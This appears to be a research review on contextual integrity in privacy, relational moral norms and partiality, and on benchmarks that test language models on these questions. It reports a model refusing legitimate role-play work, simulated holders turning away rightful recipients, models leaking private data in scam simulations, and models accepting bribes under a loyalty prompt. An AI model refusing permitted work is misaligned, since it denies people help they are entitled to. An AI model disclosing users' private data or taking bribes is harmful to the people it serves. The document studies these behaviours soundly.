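| Jordan's employer | No | The employer could use it in decisions about Jordan's job |
| A journalist | No | Publishing it would serve no medical purpose |

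The diagnosis is equally sensitive in every row, so a rule based only on the type of information would give the same verdict in all four.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) builds test items for language models in the same way. In one, a co-worker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and the person asking about it is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Jordan has also explicitly given permission to share the information. This weakens the contrast between the people asking, because if the permission covers everyone, telling the journalist doesn't breach Jordan's confidentiality.

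Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that some laws already work this way. HIPAA, the American law on health information, names the proper recipients of different kinds of information and what each may do with it. But data brokers and AI companies defend collecting information by saying it was "publicly available", which leaves out the other parameters. Similar shortcuts are common in privacy tools for chatbots. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type and found that over three-quarters proposed one method for all uses. All 11 public tools they examined were also for general use. One common technique, deleting or masking sensitive words, would keep the diagnosis in the doctor's letter from the journalist, but also from the neurologist.

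Contextual integrity has limits as a standard for scoring models. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that no norm covers some information flows, so the question of whether such a flow is appropriate may have no answer. They also note that a privacy norm can be descriptive, injunctive or both. They hold that a norm deserves respect if it serves the purposes of its context. Medical confidentiality meets this test because patients who fear exposure will hide their symptoms. A custom of letting employers read medical files would fail it, even if the custom were common.

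*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of sharing through AI assistants, cites earlier research in which people's willingness to share depended on the recipient, with family, spouse, co-workers and the public forming separate groups. People also often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation, according to *Say Something Else* (2026). A test with one correct answer per scenario is therefore easier to justify for the journalist than for the brother.

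### From judging disclosures to making them

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first tests of contextual integrity on language models. In ConfAIde, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information about 39% of the time, and in PrivacyLens (2024), leading models leaked it in over 25% of interactions. PrivacyLens also showed that a model's answers to questions about privacy don't reliably predict what it does when it carries out a task.

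Newer models still have this problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews later tests and reports that, for workplace assistants that answer from company documents, neither larger models nor longer reasoning solves it. Training a model to reason about contextual integrity reduces inappropriate disclosures, but the model still decides what to disclose. The paper therefore proposes enforcing the rules in the system around the model.

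### Conversations with someone who wants to know

Someone judging a written scenario knows who the recipient is, but someone answering a phone call has to work out who is calling, and the caller may lie. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated such exchanges with language models playing both parts. One character has a Social Security number (or its equivalent elsewhere), a bank account number or a home address, and the other tries to get it. In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer tells a woman that he can't review her citizenship application without her number. She asks for an official way to verify who he is, he answers that the secure portal also requires the number, and eventually she gives it to him.

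The researchers varied whether the current activity requires the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it. Each row of the table uses a request for an online shopper's home address to illustrate one kind of conversation. The percentages show how often the holder of the information responded appropriately across all scenarios of that kind, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both characters.

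| Who asks for the address | Fitting response | No added disposition | Trusting holder | Sceptical holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while comparing laptops | Withhold | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| A courier firm's employee, in the same chat about laptops | Withhold | 93% | 11% | 89% |
| The shop's marketing team, after a purchase | Withhold | 41% | 37% | 56% |
| The shop's delivery team, after a purchase | Share | 100% | 100% | 81% |

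Holders usually recognised that a chat about laptops doesn't call for an address, even when the person asking worked for a courier. They did much worse when a process did need the information but the wrong person asked for it. They seem to have checked whether the information was needed, but not whether the person asking was the one who needed it. Making the holder trusting had little further effect in these cases. Making the holder sceptical helped somewhat, but sceptical holders also refused almost a fifth of the requests from rightful recipients.

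The type of information also mattered. When the wrong person asked for information that a real process required, holders without an added disposition protected the Social Security number in 7 of 9 conversations, the bank account number in 3 and the home address in 1. The scenarios also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a secret-looking number made holders more careful than an unsuitable recipient did.

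Ebead and colleagues also compared two ways for the holder to decide. In the first, which the table uses, the holder works through March and Olsen's three questions. In the second, the holder lists the options and chooses the one most likely to achieve a goal. When the person asking had a relevant job but no current reason to ask, holders responded appropriately in 93% of conversations with the first method and 44% with the second. In one example, an irrigation consultant who also handles tax compliance for farm grants asks a farmer for his personal tax number. The farmer questions the request when he thinks about his role, but when he compares options he hands the number over as "the most efficient path forward".

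The researchers present the pair of conversations as an illustration, not as proof that one way of deciding protects privacy better. Their caution is sensible, because the second method never asks the holder to consider what is appropriate, and a holder who counted identity theft among the costs might have refused. Each percentage also comes from only 27 conversations, three for each of nine scenarios, so the results could look quite different with new scenarios.

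Three other models showed a broadly similar pattern. They always shared the information with rightful recipients, and when the wrong person asked for something that was really needed, they withheld it in 33% to 56% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all, even when a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend.

These disclosures are less clearly failures of the models. The models were playing people, and people do fall for scams, so a simulation in which nobody did would be a poor one. Ebead and colleagues don't report a comparison with real people in the same conversations, so we can't tell whether the simulated holders are too careless. Some of the labels are also strict. In one of the additional scenarios, an employee asks a colleague which marital status she gave the benefits desk, and she says that she is married.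 Ebead and colleagues count this as inappropriate, but many people would readily tell a colleague that.

### Information about other people

The information in Jordan's case is about one person, but a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes concern several people, and whoever shares them decides for everyone. Researchers call this *interdependent privacy*. Hussain and colleagues tested it by adding *secondary subjects*, the other people the information reveals something about, to the usual five parameters. A language model used these six parameters to write 97 short scenarios, each ending with a vague instruction to share something. Eight models then answered nine questions about each scenario.

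The models were 2024 versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the gaps between questions are more interesting than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to current systems. Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but even the best at naming the secondary subjects, Llama 3.1 70B, was right only about 80% of the time. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged that sharing would be inappropriate in 91% to 96% of cases, but identified the secondary subjects in only 61% to 73%.

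Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models can reach the right verdict without fully working out who is involved. A simpler explanation is that the models may just be cautious. Every scenario describes a violation, so a model that called all sharing inappropriate would get a perfect score. Too much caution can also do harm. In the simulated conversations, sceptical information holders turned away people who had a right to the information. Half of the scenarios would have to describe acceptable sharing before the score could distinguish judgment from caution.

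A yes-or-no question also leaves out the option of sharing part of the information, as a tactful person often does. *Say Something Else* argues that an assistant should work out how much information is enough for its purpose. If two colleagues have hospital appointments on the day of a meeting, an assistant that has to move the meeting can tell the others that the two are unavailable that day. The others can then agree on a new date without learning about the appointments.

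## What different relationships require

Professional codes state what a doctor owes a patient. People also have firm views about what housemates or cousins owe each other, though no code lists these duties. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a cross-cultural study, gives the example of cruel remarks about someone's weight, which people tolerate from their parents but not from their colleagues. Philosophers use the term *special obligation* for a duty that someone owes to particular people because of their relationship. Two accounts from psychology and anthropology try to explain which relationships bring which obligations.

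### Four models of relating to people

In *relational models theory*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that people in every society organise most of their dealings through four models. He explored the theory among the Moose people of Burkina Faso (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Relational Models Theory*). Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, matched each model with a moral motive. Their version is known as relationship regulation theory.

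| Model | How people divide things | Moral motive |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Members of the group share freely and keep no accounts | Unity: care for the group and protect it |
| Authority ranking | Shares follow rank, and those above lead and protect those below | Hierarchy: respect rank |
| Equality matching | People take turns, split evenly and return favours in kind | Equality: keep the balance |
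| Market pricing | Shares follow a rate, such as a price or a wage | Proportionality: reward according to merit |

A relationship usually combines several of Fiske's relational models. Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, quote his example of two roommates. They lend each other records freely, the one who is expert at a task bosses the other about, they split the petrol for a trip, and one sells the other a bicycle. So either can take a record from the shelf without asking, but taking the bicycle without paying is theft. Fiske also describes two kinds of interaction outside the models. In *asocial* interactions one person uses another, as in armed robbery, and in *null* interactions people take no account of each other.

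According to this theory, many moral disagreements arise because people apply different models to the same relationship. If one sibling thinks an inheritance should go to whoever needs it most and another wants equal shares, both are following a recognisable moral rule.

The theory's flexibility makes it hard to test. Fiske says each culture decides when a model applies, to whom and in what form. Equality matching, for example, can mean equal treatment, equal results or equal opportunity. Someone who knows only the four models can describe almost any verdict after hearing it, but would need to know the local rules to predict it.

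### Four functions, measured in advance

Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, measured the local rules first and then used them to predict verdicts. Their *relational norms* account starts from four functions that a relationship between two people can serve:

- *Care* means giving help according to need, without expecting a return. It includes keeping someone safe and encouraging them to learn.
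- *Reciprocity* coordinates people of similar standing. The group's later work calls this function *transaction*.
- *Hierarchy* coordinates people of unequal authority.
- *Mating* covers finding and keeping a sexual partner.

In the first study, 423 people, representative of the United States in age, race and gender, considered 20 common relationships. They rated how much the best possible relationship of each kind should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). The table gives the average ratings for three of them.

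| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

(The −14 follows from the partners' average of 65 over the four functions.)

People disagreed a good deal around these averages, especially about hierarchy. Ratings of how much care there should be between boss and employee had a standard deviation of 50, so many people expect a fair amount and many others think it is out of place.

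When the researchers grouped relationships with similar profiles, parents and their children under 18 were in the same group as teacher and student and boss and employee. Parents and their adult children were in a group with siblings and extended family. Parent and child are equally related in both cases, so kinship alone can't account for the difference.

For the second study, 15 trained judges rated how much each of 86 everyday acts would weaken each function, without considering whether the act was wrong. Walking away from someone who is crying, for instance, strongly weakens care and somewhat weakens mating. The researchers chose 12 acts, three per function. They assigned each of 1,320 new participants to one of ten relationships and asked how morally wrong each act would be in that relationship, from 0 to 100. One item described an employee refusing a boss's reasonable order. These participants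 were not told about the four functions.

The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments. Expectations alone explained 30% of the variation in wrongness judgments, while how often people thought such acts happen explained 8%. A model that combined these two measures with how specifically an act targets one function explained 63%. People judged rarer acts more harshly, and also acts that weaken several functions at once.

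Earp and colleagues then compared relational norms with three simpler predictors: how close two people are, how much they affect each other's lives (*interdependence*) and how closely related they are genetically (*kinship*). Kinship was a serious candidate because McManus, Mason and Young (2021) had found, in experiments with 1,310 people, that relatedness affects judgments about the duty to help strangers, cousins and siblings. A model with relational norms explained 69% of the variation in average wrongness, while models with closeness, interdependence or kinship each explained 44%.

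The identical 44% suggests that none of the three simpler predictors contributed much. None had a statistically significant relationship with wrongness, so the 44% presumably comes from the other predictors in the models. If so, relational norms added about 25 percentage points.

The comparison favours relational norms in one respect, because they describe each relationship with four numbers and closeness describes it with only one. With four numbers, relational norms can predict that disobedience is worse towards a boss while walking away from someone in tears is worse towards a partner. Closeness can only make all twelve acts worse or better together. The published comparison doesn't include a stronger alternative in which closeness matters more for some kinds of act than for others.

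The account also worked much better for some functions than for others. Earp and colleagues checked whether pairs of relationships with similar expectations also had similar patterns of wrongness. The correlation was 0.69 for mating and 0.50 for care, but only 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result for mating is the least surprising, because hardly anyone thinks it wrong to refuse sex to a colleague. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) amended several figures in the paper, including these four correlations, without changing its conclusions.

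The researchers suggest that their reciprocity function combines two things. Traders and strangers keep track of who owes what, whereas friends and relatives respond to each other's needs as they arise. Fiske's theory already separates these, classing the first as equality matching or market pricing and the second as communal sharing. But his theory has no category for mating and lists sex among the expressions of communal sharing. Siblings share many things communally but must not have sex, so the four functions include a distinction that is missing from Fiske's four models.

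### Refusing to lend money

Suppose Dana's car has broken down. She needs $300 to repair it so she can get to work, and she can repay the money on payday. She asks someone who could easily afford to lend it, and that person refuses. The table applies the two accounts to this case. The last column gives the verdicts the accounts suggest for an American setting. These verdicts do not come from survey data.

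| Who refuses | Relational models | Relational norms | Is the refusal wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parent | Communal sharing: help follows need | Care is expected | Usually, without a good reason |
| A close friend | Communal sharing, with some equality matching | Care and reciprocity are expected | Often, and more so if Dana has lent the friend money before |
| Her employer | Authority ranking, with market pricing for wages | Hierarchy is expected, and care hardly at all | Hardly |
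| A stranger | None, or market pricing | Little is expected | No |

The reason for a refusal can reverse the first verdict. If Dana has gambled away her last three loans, her parent may refuse her another for her own good. Care includes encouraging someone to learn, so the refusal would then serve the function of care, even though it seems to violate it.

The two accounts differ on what the employer owes Dana. In authority ranking, superiors owe protection to the people under them, which gives Dana some claim on a boss who could easily help. The American ratings put care between boss and employee at only 8, which gives her almost no claim. A survey could show which prediction is right, though the answer would probably vary by country. If the employer were holding back wages that Dana had already earned, that would be wrong under both accounts.

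Closeness alone would also predict the rough order of the four verdicts, so this act is a poor test of the relational accounts. Refusing an order is a better test, because closeness alone predicts that people will object more when Dana refuses a friend than when she refuses her boss. If each tells her to rewrite a letter, few people will mind her refusing the friend, but they may object to her refusing the boss.

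Both accounts allow for cultural differences, and Earp and colleagues caution that their own ratings come from the United States. They cite research in which Hindu participants in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider circle of people, including strangers, than participants in New Haven, Connecticut, did. In another study, American wives thought that a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives thought the opposite. If Dana and her mother-in-law both needed the $300 that Dana's husband had, the two groups of wives would disagree about which of them he may refuse.

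### Who may react to a wrong

If Dana thinks that her friend treated her badly, other people may also react, and their relationship to the friend affects what they may do. A norm about how to respond to a breach of another norm is a *metanorm*. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, compared people's and models' views of metanorms with a dataset called NormReact. (The first author is Sunny Rai, not the Tage Rai who wrote with Fiske.)

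The researchers took 450 everyday violations from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb about real-life stories. In a typical one, a man wears his friend's and brother's underwear. Each of 871 participants judged three scenarios. They said what the violator would feel, and how three kinds of observer would feel and act: *strong ties* (family and close friends), *weak ties* (coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends) and strangers. They also said what each observer *should* do. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise or celebrate.

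| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47% of the emotions people expected from close ties and 65% of those they expected from strangers. People thus expected strangers to condemn the most and intervene the least, which makes sense if intervening requires some standing with the person. Shame and guilt fell from about 19% for close ties to 9% for strangers. A man may be ashamed of what his brother did, and that can lead him to apologise to the victim or talk to his brother privately.

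People also expected observers to gossip but did not think they should, so the descriptive and injunctive norms differed here too.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models with published weights answered the same questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the violations ratings similar to people's, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated them as less wrong than people did. The models were much less accurate at predicting what would happen after a violation.

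All six models predicted more punishment than people did. The three smaller models overestimated gossip by up to 66 points for weak ties, anger by up to 27 and disgust by up to 16. The three larger models overestimated contempt among weak ties and strangers by up to 18. All six predicted too little shame and guilt among close ties, at 4% to 11%, and almost none among other observers. A user who asked one of these models how their family would react to a mistake would hear too much about anger and too little about relatives who feel implicated and want to put things right.

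When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers moved from gossip to verbal confrontation. People preferred restraint in both cases. The larger models and one of the smaller ones did shift towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger, so they had learned something about how the right to react depends on one's relationship to the violator. Rai and colleagues' conclusion that current models lack this idea is therefore too strong. The results fit a milder reading, in which the models' answers shift in the right direction but start from too harsh a baseline.

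Rai and colleagues also sorted the answers by whether they involved punishing the violator in any way, and scored the models with F1. For what observers would do, they report that the average F1 fell from 0.8 for strong ties to 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere they give 0.69 for strong ties and 0.56 for weak ties, so the exact values are uncertain. They take the decline as evidence that models understand strangers' behaviour least.

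F1 can fall this way without any change in understanding, because it depends on how common the predicted class is. A program that always predicts punishment finds every case of it, and is right in a share $p$ of its predictions, where $p$ is how often people expect punishment. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

People said that observers would or should do nothing 22%, 38% and 60% of the time, so $p$ is at most about 0.78, 0.62 and 0.40. The program would score at most 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57. It ignores relationships, yet its score drops by about as much as the models' did. The calculation is rough because the test used the majority answer for each scenario, not the share of all answers. But it means the overestimates of gossip, anger and confrontation are better evidence of a problem than the falling F1.

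The comparison is with how people expect observers to act, not how observers really act. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If the participants did so, the models are further from real behaviour than from the survey answers. The participants' answers also concern only American society.

### Which relationships the tests cover

NormReact varies only how close the relationship is. It puts parents and friends in one category and all coworkers in another, so it can't show whether models distinguish a mother's standing from a friend's. It also can't capture the standing that comes from hierarchy. For example, a boss is a weak tie, but few people would say she should keep quiet when an employee takes credit for a colleague's work.

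Other tests on models also rely mainly on closeness. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies how close a witness is to the offender they might report. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and replaced the stranger who would benefit with someone close, such as a family member. This raised willingness to break the rule by 12 percentage points among 132 people surveyed, compared with 8 points for spelling out the good consequences. Most of the 22 models reacted more strongly to the consequences than to closeness.

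Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to using Fiske's theory in *Social Arena*. They sampled scenarios evenly across his four relational models and a null case, as well as other dimensions, and had 15 language models each write a character's next reply. In one scenario, two former colleagues meet for coffee after one has founded a successful company and the other faces a reorganisation. Human annotators cast over 17,000 votes comparing pairs of replies.

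The models ranked differently in scenes with family, friends, strangers, romantic partners, and superiors and subordinates. Within each kind of scene, both halves of the data gave much the same ranking, so the differences are not just noise. A model that writes well as a friend may therefore write less well as a subordinate. But annotators rated how good each reply was, which depends on tact and style as well as on what the relationship requires.

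Such ratings are hard to automate. On 152 of these comparisons, a human annotator matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it 43% to 45% of the time.

These studies mostly cover helping, loyalty and the right to rebuke. None tests whether a model judges breaking a promise of repayment, disobeying or skipping one's turn as more or less wrong depending on the relationship. They also don't compare friendly relatives with estranged ones, a difference McManus and colleagues examined in people.

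Earp's design would cover much of this and would take little compute to run on a model. Researchers would ask the model to rate how wrong each of the 12 acts is in each of the ten relationships, then compare its answers with the published human ratings. This would show whether the model's errors depend on how close the relationship is, for example, whether it rates disobeying a boss as less wrong than disobeying a friend. The comparison should use the human ratings and not the theory's predictions, because relational norms predicted people's judgments of reciprocity so poorly.

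### When a model takes one of the roles

A model can also be one of the two parties in a relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a chatbot that declines to discuss personal matters after a user says they feel lonely and depressed. That reply would be out of place in a mental health app but more defensible from a chatbot used as a maths tutor. Earp and colleagues leave open whether people will apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems in the same roles, and whether they should.

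*Do people expect different behavior from large language models (2026)* studied a related question using the dictator game, in which one party decides how to split a sum of money with another. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a language model acting for a person made the decision, although their ratings of the other splits differed somewhat. The game doesn't involve relationships such as those with a parent, friend or boss, so the result doesn't show whether people would expect care from an AI companion or deference from an AI assistant.

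## Favouring people who are close

Earp and colleagues measured what people expect of each relationship, but a common expectation can be unjustified. Most people give the interests of friends and relatives more weight than those of strangers, which philosophers call *partiality*. Philosophers disagree about whether morality requires this, permits it or condemns it as favouritism. How to score a model that tells a user to report her brother to the police depends partly on which view is right.

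The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts special obligations with *natural duties*, which everyone owes to everyone. Anyone who sees a man poison a stranger's drink has to warn the stranger. But if a friend gives up alcohol for Lent, only someone who promised to remind him has to. The promise is part of the reason for the duty, whereas seeing the poisoning only makes the warning possible.

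### The case that closeness creates duties

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues for special obligations in three steps:

1. We have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake.
2. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of obligations to the other person.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

The argument depends mostly on the link between valuing a relationship and having obligations to the other person. Someone who saw no more reason to visit a friend in hospital than to visit any other patient would hardly count as valuing the friendship. The argument also applies to parents and siblings, whom nobody chooses.

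Scheffler's argument may imply duties where there are none, however. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. The group is worthwhile, so the residents have some reason to value belonging to it, but a resident who stays at home hasn't failed in any duty. Scheffler therefore needs to say which relationships create duties.

Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best results overall, have a more serious reply. They can explain most of the same duties without special obligations. Henry Sidgwick argued that most people help others out of natural affection, and that people suffer when those they rely on let them down. So the world goes better if people look after those close to them. On this account, people have a duty to help their friends only because doing so is an efficient way to carry out their duty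 to everybody.

The consequentialist's account and Scheffler's differ when helping a stranger would do slightly more good and not harm the friendship. The consequentialist has to recommend helping the stranger, but most people would help the friend and think they were right. Those judgments support Scheffler's account only if we can trust them.

### The case that closeness only biases judgment

Scheffler's critics can argue that we can't:

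1. Everyone's interests count equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between people.
2. Being my friend or my sister is not such a difference, since my sister doesn't suffer more than a stranger or need help more.
3. Evolution would have made us feel bound to relatives and allies whether or not we really are, because protecting them helped our genes survive.
4. So the feeling of obligation is no evidence of a duty, and acting on it is a bias.

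The evolutionary step is weaker than it looks, because where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false. Natural selection may also explain why we accept that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true, and few people would doubt logic for that reason.

The claim that friendship makes no moral difference is harder to answer. The most promising reply treats relationships as *intensifiers*. You have the same reason to save a drowning friend as a drowning stranger, because a person is in danger, but friendship makes that reason stronger for you. On this view, your friend is worth no more than anyone else, yet you ought to save her first. Defenders of the view still have to explain why friendship has that effect. The view is also hard to apply to loyalty, because we have no general duty of loyalty for friendship to strengthen.

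That weakness matters when a friend commits a crime, because keeping quiet is an act of loyalty. W. D. Ross held that we owe more to those close to us without owing less to others, which fits a person who spends her own money on a friend's dinner. But if she hides the friend's burglary, her loyalty harms the household that lost its valuables.

Few defenders of special obligations think these obligations excuse everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who discovers that her dearest friend is a serial killer has an obligation to protect him, but a stronger reason to go to the police. Defenders and critics of special obligations would thus both have her report him. They are more likely to disagree about a friend who pads an expense claim, so a good test should vary how serious the crime is as well as how close the offender is.

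### The whistleblower study

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, published in April 2026, varies both the closeness of the relationship and the severity of the crime. Each scenario describes someone who witnesses one of three crimes, at one of four levels of severity.

| Crime | Minor | Moderate | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | A shove in a hallway | One blow that leaves a bruise | Repeated punches | A beating that breaks bones |
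| Expense fraud | $20 | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Burglary | Small goods, through an open door | Boxed goods, by lifting a latch | Shelves of goods, by smashing a door | Whole stockrooms, by cutting a gate |

The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The researchers asked what is right, what people do and what the model itself does. They asked each of these three questions at four levels of severity and four of closeness, which makes 48 combinations. Each combination had 27 prompts, covering three crimes, three descriptions of the severity level and three wordings for the degree of closeness, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

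The researchers put the questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason. They mostly favoured reporting, both when judging what is right, where medians were above 0.9, and when deciding what they would do themselves. But they predicted that people report only about half the time.

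The researchers write that reporting fell as the offender became closer, for all three questions and all six models. They also write that relationships have "a negligible influence" on judgments of what is right, and cite the high medians as evidence. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if closeness always lowered the rate, but only slightly. The medians can't show that the effect was slight, because a median doesn't depend on how low the lowest values are. The next table shows invented rates for one model.

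| Severity | Stranger | Acquaintance | Friend | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Moderate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Major | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Critical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median of these 16 rates is 1.00 and their average is 0.92, which fits the published summary. But this model's support for reporting a minor crime falls by almost half when the offender is a relative rather than a stranger. The safest reading is that closeness makes the models judge reporting less right, by a small amount on average but possibly by a large amount for minor crimes. Philosophers are also most likely to disagree about minor crimes. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could check this.

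### Whether the models contradict themselves

The researchers call the gap between the models' predictions and their decisions a structural inconsistency, although the two can reasonably differ. People seem to have the same gap. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) examined whether people who would protect someone close after a crime also think it right to do so and, as its title suggests, found that they generally don't.

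When o3-mini judged it right to report the best friend's burglary, it wrote that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, which is one position in the philosophical debate. A better criticism, which the researchers also make, is that models that consistently give loyalty little weight may be internally coherent yet "culturally selective".

The wording may also make the models seem more impartial than they are. A mother could believe that reporting her son would be right and that keeping quiet would also be permissible. She would have to answer yes to "Is it right to report it?" The study included no question about whether silence would be wrong.

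The researchers studied the models' reasons by counting words that a published dictionary links to moral values. Words linked to loyalty were more common when the offender was closer, especially in predictions about people. Part of that increase may arise because the dictionary counts "family" and "kin" as loyalty words, and a model will often use them when explaining an answer about a relative. That overlap can't easily explain why loyalty words were more common in predictions than in verdicts, since both concerned the same offenders. A trained classifier, used in place of the dictionary, gave similar results.

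The human check was too small to support firm conclusions. Four annotators judged 80 cases, and all four agreed in 61% of them. The models' predictions ranked the cases in almost the same order as the annotators' answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but the rates differed by about a quarter on average. Since the annotators were judging what the witness *should* do, the similar ranking hints that they wanted some offences reported but not others, in line with the models' predictions. If so, the models' verdicts may have been stricter than the annotators', but the paper doesn't compare the two.

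The researchers suspect that the strictness comes partly from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They compared four versions of OLMo, a model with public weights, which differed in size and in the kind of post-training. The share of "report" answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 when the models judged what is right and from 0.11 to 0.78 when they predicted what people do. One version answered "report" more often when predicting than when judging. Post-training evidently makes a difference, but all four versions had been through it, so the comparison can't show that it makes models stricter.

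### How people respond when someone close does wrong

Human studies mostly find that people protect those they love. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants, in which people consistently expected to protect someone close who had done wrong, particularly after serious acts. The effect of seriousness is surprising if people weigh loyalty against the harm done, because a serious enough harm should outweigh loyalty. One possible explanation is that a friend who has committed a petty offence faces little punishment and so needs little protection.

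These participants were predicting their own behaviour. Warren reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that the researchers thought people might underestimate how willing they would be to lie to the police for someone they love. Participants were less protective when they thought about themselves in the third person.

*The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* looked at behaviour directly, by recording whether children told on two puppets they had watched steal. The puppets belonged either to the child's own group or to another, and they took either one or nine of someone's ten gemstones. The study's subtitle, "When Loyalty Trumps Other Moral Concerns", summarises the outcome.

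People seem to regard helping relatives as a duty. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. When the person chose between the two, participants thought better of someone who helped the relative. A sense of obligation to family would explain both results, because people get little credit for meeting an obligation and are blamed for neglecting it. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) also found that people rated someone who acted impartially as less moral than someone who favoured a loved one, in both life-or-death and everyday scenarios.

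So people may approve of partiality when it means helping and be more doubtful when it means covering up a crime. That matches the philosophical arguments, in which the intensifier view explains a duty to rescue a friend much better than a duty to hide what the friend did. A benchmark that combined both kinds of case into a single "loyalty" score would lose this difference.

Closeness to a wrongdoer can also change the kind of response people choose. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) describes five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people. When the wrongdoer was close to them, participants wanted less punishment by the authorities, but they imposed more punishment themselves and were more likely to confront the person. In the whistleblower study, models could only choose between reporting and not reporting, so a sister who makes her brother return the money without telling the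 police would be counted the same as one who does nothing.

*Culture of Silence* (De La Fuente Vilar, Hope and colleagues, September 2026) found no clear effect of closeness on how much witnesses disclosed. In the study, 163 people from Britain and China wrote a witness report about a road incident. The driver at fault was someone important to the participant, a stranger from the same culture or a stranger from a different one. Participants gave somewhat more information about a stranger from another culture, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 206 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also measured how much people disclosed once they were making a report, and a loyal friend might never make one.

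British participants disclosed significantly more than Chinese participants, which the researchers attribute to a more explicit style of communication. Much of the evidence on protecting loved ones comes from Western samples. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the pattern differs elsewhere, and their title, *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, implies that it does.

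### Friends and strangers in life-or-death choices

Other tests suggest that models are less partial than people. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 scenarios from an online game based on the trolley problem, in which players choose whether to divert a runaway trolley onto another track. In one scenario, the trolley is heading for the player's best friend. About 10.3 million player votes were cast, and 75% were for saving the friend by diverting the trolley towards a stranger. Of the 15 model configurations, which included some models both with and without extended reasoning, only Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 made that choice.

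The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's list of scenarios has one stranger die in the friend's place, while its discussion has five. The paper also lists a scenario in which 72% of voters would kill their own mother to save five people, which seems inconsistent with the loyalty of the other voters. Perhaps some of the descriptions don't match what the players saw. The models also answered as "an ethics expert", which may have encouraged textbook impartiality.

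Changing the instruction had a larger effect than these doubts could explain. When the prompt told models to be guided by family loyalty, 81% of their answers saved the friend, compared with 13% when it told them to be guided by fairness. In the scenarios involving a bribe, the loyalty instruction also led to 75% of answers accepting it, while under nearly all the other instructions none did. A developer who told a model to value loyalty so that it would respect family ties might therefore get a more corruptible model.

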